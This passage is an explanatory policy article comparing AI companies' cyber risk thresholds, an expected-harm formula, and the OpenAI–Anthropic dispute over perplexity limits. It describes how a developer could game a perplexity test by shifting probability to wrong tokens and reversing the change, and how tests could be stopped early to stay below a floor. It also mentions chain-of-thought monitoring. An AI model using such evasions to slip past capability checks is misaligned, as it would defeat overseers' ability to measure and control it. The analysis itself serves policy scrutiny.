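The drafters partly anticipated this problem. Under the third draft, companies had to start assessing risks while a model was still in development. But a company that put a powerful model to significant internal use without planning to sell it in the EU only had to "consider" notifying the AI Office. Under Commitment 4 of the final Code, signatories promise to stop developing a model if they find its risks unacceptable. If the lawyers are right about the exemption, the Commission may be unable to enforce that promise until the model reaches the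 market.

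## Comparing AI companies' thresholds, and the dispute over perplexity

The EU Code of Practice lets each company write its own risk tiers, and the companies' safety frameworks show how much such tiers can differ. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, frontier developers promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards, but they chose the wording themselves. In July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) proposed converting the different wordings into a common unit, the additional harm a model is expected to cause. In November, OpenAI proposed limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and Anthropic objected within two weeks.

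### How three companies word a cyber threshold

Anterola and colleagues compared these documents:

| Document | What a model must do to cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (February 2026) | No threshold for cyberattacks |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Help with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
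| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025), "High" level | Make attacks easier to scale up, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of relevant flaws |
| The same OpenAI framework, "Critical" level | Exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only the goal |

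An earlier version of Anthropic's main safety policy mentioned the ability to automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, but said that the exact threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. Version 3.0 dropped the category. However, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) noted in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework with tiers for cyber risk.

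Anthropic withheld Mythos two months after dropping the category, while OpenAI, which had two written cyber thresholds, released GPT-5.5 after similar test results. A written threshold is evidently a poor guide to how cautious a company will be, although outsiders can check a decision against it.

The wording of OpenAI's framework may soon change. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used version 2 of the framework to rate Astra, according to *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델* (2026), a post on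 a Korean developers' forum. Version 2 requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release.

### Why one result crosses one company's line and not another's

A model that completes an attack on a reasonably well-defended test network in four runs out of ten has probably reached OpenAI's High level, because it can automate a whole operation. The result doesn't show that the model has reached the Critical level, because the test covered one network rather than many real systems. Anthropic's main policy sets no cyber threshold.

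Besides the test result, Google DeepMind would need to know who will use the model, because its threshold depends on additional harm. If only 20 vetted security teams get access, the model might add very little harm, and the company could conclude that the model is below the threshold. Anterola and colleagues describe OpenAI's thresholds as capability-based and Google DeepMind's as outcome-based, and point out that the same model could reach High at OpenAI without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold.

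The companies also use different baselines. Google DeepMind compares the help a model gives with what is possible without generative AI, while Amazon compares it with what other publicly available research and tools provide. Suppose an attacker with moderate skills succeeds 10% of the time without AI, 20% with a freely downloadable model, and 22% with a new model. The new model adds 12 percentage points by Google DeepMind's comparison but only 2 by Amazon's. Five such models released in turn could raise the success rate from 20% to 30%, with each adding only 2 points to what was already available. OpenAI doesn't specify a baseline for either of its two levels.

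Jackson and colleagues collected other companies' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. Even the names of the levels are misleading. Amazon's "critical" level, which involves substantial help to a moderately skilled attacker, looks closer to Microsoft's "high" level than to its "critical" one. To reach the threshold set by Magic, a smaller AI developer, a model would have to cut an expert attacker's costs for certain tasks at least tenfold. Meta compared costs with black-market prices, which can change even if the model doesn't. Cohere and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk but had no threshold for it, and xAI relied on a policy of refusing harmful requests.

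Companies have a commercial reason to care how their competitors word their thresholds, because a company that adopts a looser one and releases sooner takes customers from the rest. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that its precautions will protect society only if other developers take similar ones, and Anthropic has called safety "a collective action problem". These statements suggest that the companies might accept a common minimum, though each would presumably prefer one close to what it already does.

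### Turning a capability into expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose a common floor together with a shared way of measuring whether a model has reached it. Companies could still set stricter thresholds. For cyber and biological misuse, the method estimates the additional harm per year from each type of attack:

additional harm = s × (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. Values marked 1 assume attackers have the model, and those marked 0 are the baseline without AI. The multiplier s adjusts for how the company releases the model. It is 1 for public access through the company's own servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for an open model, because users can copy it and remove its safeguards. The final figure is the sum of the results for all types of attack.

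With invented numbers, one type of attack might look like this:

| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 10% | $1 million | $100 million |
| With the model | 2,000 | 15% | $1 million | $300 million |

In this invented example, the model adds $200 million a year in harm if the public can use it, and the limit on additional harm is $50 million. The multipliers below are also invented.

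| Release | s | Additional harm | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model | 1.5 | $300 million | No |
| Public access | 1 | $200 million | No |
| Vetted customers | 0.1 | $20 million | Yes |
| Company staff only | 0.01 | $2 million | Yes |

A capability threshold would give the model the same rating in all four rows. Under the expected-harm calculation, the company must reduce exposure to a quarter of what public access would create, and an auditor can check whether it has.

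Tests of the model provide evidence about an attack's chance of success, but not about how many more people will attempt one. If the number of attempts had stayed at 1,000, the model would have added only $50 million, exactly the limit. Two companies could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to release the model, because they expect different numbers of attempts.

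Small improvements can also add up over a long attack. When every stage of an attack must succeed, the method multiplies the stages' probabilities. An attacker with an 80% chance at each of five stages succeeds 33% of the time, and raising each chance to 90% raises the total to 59%. A threshold based on a single stage could miss most of that increase.

### What the method says about cyber risk

Anterola and colleagues base their own estimate on global cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They conclude that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add more than $1 billion in damage a year if it were publicly available. To keep the added damage below $1 billion, a company would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access, which implies that public access would add about $67 billion a year.

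These figures are very uncertain. The researchers chose many of the inputs themselves, including the multipliers for different kinds of release, and describe them as illustrative. They suggest replacing these inputs with real incident data, audits of safeguards and estimates collected through the IDEA protocol. If the baseline were $100 billion and everything else stayed in proportion, the model would add about $13 billion under public access, and exposure would need to fall only to about 7.5% to meet the limit. Public access would exceed the limit with either baseline, but a vetting scheme that reduced exposure to 5% would pass with the lower baseline and fail with the higher one.

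The $1 billion benchmark also doesn't match the calculation well. It comes from a California law, SB-53, which applies it to damage from a single incident, whereas the calculation adds up the damage from a year of incidents. A thousand attacks in a year that each cost $1 million would reach the benchmark in the calculation, but none would come close to it under the law. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only to indicate scale.

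For a floor, they suggest a series of capability levels that do not depend on the dollar figures. The lowest is the ability to complete the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack at all, which no model had done before 2026. A model that reached this level would need stronger safeguards, but the rule would not decide whether its developer could release it. Despite the work of translating capabilities into harm, the most usable result for cyber risk is a capability threshold that every company would share.

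"At all" still needs a definition. Anterola and colleagues would fix the number of runs in advance and apply the rule when the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. They want to prevent a single lucky run from triggering the rule. But with the type of interval they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever at least one run succeeds, so a single lucky run can still trigger it.

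False reassurance is probably the bigger problem. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all ten runs about 60% of the time and appear to be below the floor. With 50 runs, that would happen only about 8% of the time. Models also complete more of the attack when they can work for longer, so a company could stay below the floor by stopping its tests early. The proposal therefore fixes a budget of 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per run.

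Outsiders could check the success rate now, using the same simulated network for every company. To check a claim that vetting had reduced exposure to 1.5%, they would need much deeper access, including data on how often unsuitable customers got through and how often users evaded monitoring. No authority enforces a common minimum standard. SB-53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework, so a company with a weak framework is at less risk of a penalty. Anterola and colleagues think the EU Code or a successor to SB-53 could add enforcement.

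### No figure for biology, and a speed test for AI research

The same formula did not produce a usable floor for biological risk. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to fill in its terms, so they used it to identify what information is missing. Guesses would not be good enough. If plausible estimates of the number of attempts differ by a factor of 100 and estimates of the harm by a factor of 1,000, the results can differ by a factor of 100,000, and a regulator could justify almost any limit by choosing from that range.

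Given this negative result, someone who wants a common biological threshold can still propose one based on capability, but shouldn't claim that it rests on a reliable calculation of harm.

Automated AI research needed a different approach because it could make many risks worse at once, including loss of control and the concentration of power, rather than lead to one particular kind of harm. The proposed rule is to measure AI progress, work out the normal trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. Suppose a measure of capability normally rises by 10 points a year and new models usually land within 2 points of the trend. A model released six months after the last one should score about 5 points higher. One that scored 12 points higher would break the trend and trigger the rule.

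Anterola and colleagues say that this rule already covers the wording of all three companies, which makes it the easiest of their floors to reconcile with existing policies. However, the rule could miss a gradual acceleration. If the pace of progress increased by a tenth every six months and the company recalculated the trend each time, no model would look unusual, yet the pace would double in less than four years. Fixing the trend at an agreed starting date would avoid this. The companies would also have to agree on how to measure progress, which OpenAI and Anthropic were soon arguing about in public.

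### What perplexity measures

During pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it did not see in training, and a lower score means better predictions.

To calculate it, take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If there are n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

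log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

For four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the log-perplexity is about 1.04 and the perplexity about 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers also call log-perplexity "cross-entropy loss" or "loss".

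OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's own measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. The log-perplexities below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column assumes natural logarithms, which are usual for this measure.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
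| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

The differences look small because they are averages over every token, including many that are easy to predict. OpenAI measured them on its internal source code, according to Cornelißen's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Another company can't reproduce the figures without access to that code.

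### OpenAI's case for a common limit

Pachocki argues that the techniques used to build AI systems mostly use intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. On this view, unexpected abilities appear mainly when prediction improves. A limit on perplexity could therefore delay abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone was a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes down. On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with adequate safeguards required before each step (Constantin,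 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on perplexity would not become more lenient as training methods improved, because a better-trained model has a lower perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Don't Worry About the Vase's roundup of reactions, a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus made this point but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure. Ajeya Cotra, also at METR, called perplexity a natural choice for many plans to slow AI development.

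The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki admits that he doesn't know which will come next. This uncertainty supports caution about moving to untested levels, but it also makes any particular limit hard to defend. No one can say that a log-perplexity of 0.70 is acceptably safe and 0.69 is not, or convert the difference into expected harm.

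### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objected to basing a limit on it, arguing that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model improves by trying tasks and getting rewards for good results.

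OpenAI's own data provide the best evidence for the first objection. Don't Worry About the Vase noted that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mostly through reinforcement learning and the shift to models that reason before answering. A company that used loss to apply the speed test for AI research would have seen almost no progress over that period, then a sudden break in the trend in 2026, when the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall steeply.

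A developer could game a perplexity test by adjusting a model to always give 10% of its probability to obviously wrong tokens. This would multiply the probability of every correct token by 0.9 and raise the log-perplexity by about 0.11, for example from 0.70 to 0.81. The model would still rank the plausible tokens in the same order, so it would be almost as useful, and the developer could reverse the change after the test.

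Critics disagree about how much this matters. In the comments on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Zach Stein-Perlman said that perplexity would be easy to raise without losing much useful ability. Davidmanheim replied that most other measures would be even easier to manipulate, but that deliberate sabotage on a known set of text would be simple. An auditor with access to the model could probably detect the crude trick above, but a company's unaudited report of its own score would be much weaker evidence.

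The third objection follows from the first. If a limit applies only to pretraining, a company that reaches it can keep improving the model through reinforcement learning. The limit might then change how companies make progress more than how fast they make it. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" leaves room to restrict reinforcement learning too, so Kaplan's objection is strongest against a limit on loss alone. But a broader limit would depend heavily on those other measurements, which OpenAI had not specified.

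Stein-Perlman also objected to the whole approach of limiting models. He argued that researchers could keep finding better methods during a pause, which would allow a sudden jump in capabilities once the pause ended or someone stole the methods. He preferred limits on computation or compulsory delays before companies use new models. Better measurement of perplexity would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what a pause should stop.

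### The same text in more pieces

Companies divide text into tokens differently. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token.

Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with each model's negative log probabilities adding up to 90. The first model divides the passage into 100 tokens, so its log-perplexity is 0.90. The second divides it into 130 tokens, so its log-perplexity is 0.69. The second model appears to have reached the range where OpenAI expects transformative abilities, while the first appears no better than GPT-4.

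Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference. OpenAI employees quickly replied that this adjustment would be easy and that they had not been making a specific proposal. Davidmanheim objected partly to the procedure, arguing that a company that wants a common rule should not leave its rivals to explain why the first version is unfair to them.

A common test would also need text that every company's models can read but none has trained on. OpenAI's source code is a poor candidate, because its own models may be more used to its programmers' style. OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of such unseen text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of OpenAI's curve might be partly an artefact of the measurement. An outside body could hold a fresh collection and run the tests, much as the UK AI Security Institute tests models on its simulated network.

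### Agreement on the evidence, but not on the limit

Pachocki and Kaplan both want companies to share measurements they usually keep secret, and both published their own. Both think uncertainty about alignment is a reason to pace development, and Kaplan wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. They also agree that one can learn something important about a pretrained model from its loss.

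Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about whether perplexity is informative enough to determine when a company must stop. The answer depends partly on whether dangerous new abilities come mainly from pretraining or from reinforcement learning. Developers could investigate this by taking models with the same loss, giving them different amounts of reinforcement learning, and testing all of them for the abilities in the companies' thresholds. Pachocki would have reason to give perplexity less weight if the results differed widely, while similar results would weaken Kaplan's first objection.

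Each company also has money at stake. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures helps competitors judge OpenAI's position, and Anthropic accepted the same disadvantage. An unadjusted limit on perplexity per token would tend to stop Anthropic first. A limit on pretraining alone would leave companies free to use reinforcement learning, which accounted for much of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025. But the losses of OpenAI's models have fallen sharply since then, and its next internal model has a lower loss still, so a limit could soon constrain OpenAI too. Both companies have reason to prefer a measure on which they are still far from the limit, though neither's position is obviously just a disguise for its interests.

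Other factions have less to gain from the proposal. Developers of open models might find it easier to accept than a duty to monitor users, because a limit on loss applies before release and treats open and closed models alike. The proposal does almost nothing for rights campaigners, whose concerns include much weaker software.

### Standards due in January 2027

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives the companies a reason to keep negotiating. AI companies signed this set of voluntary commitments with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start work a month before they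 have a common standard to apply.

According to Don't Worry About the Vase, Altman described the accord as an agreement by the labs to establish standards and best practices, and suggested that discussing perplexity could help. By that description, the companies would set the standards they have to meet. If they draft the text alone, campaigners and independent researchers will have less say than the NRDC had over wood stoves, where it could refuse to agree to the limits.

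Standards for internal controls also don't need to include a limit on what a model can do. They could require a company to name the person who approves a release, keep records of safety tests and show them to auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI could probably both accept such rules by the end of January without agreeing on perplexity. An auditor could check whether the named person had approved a model, but would still have to use the company's own threshold to judge whether the approval was justified.
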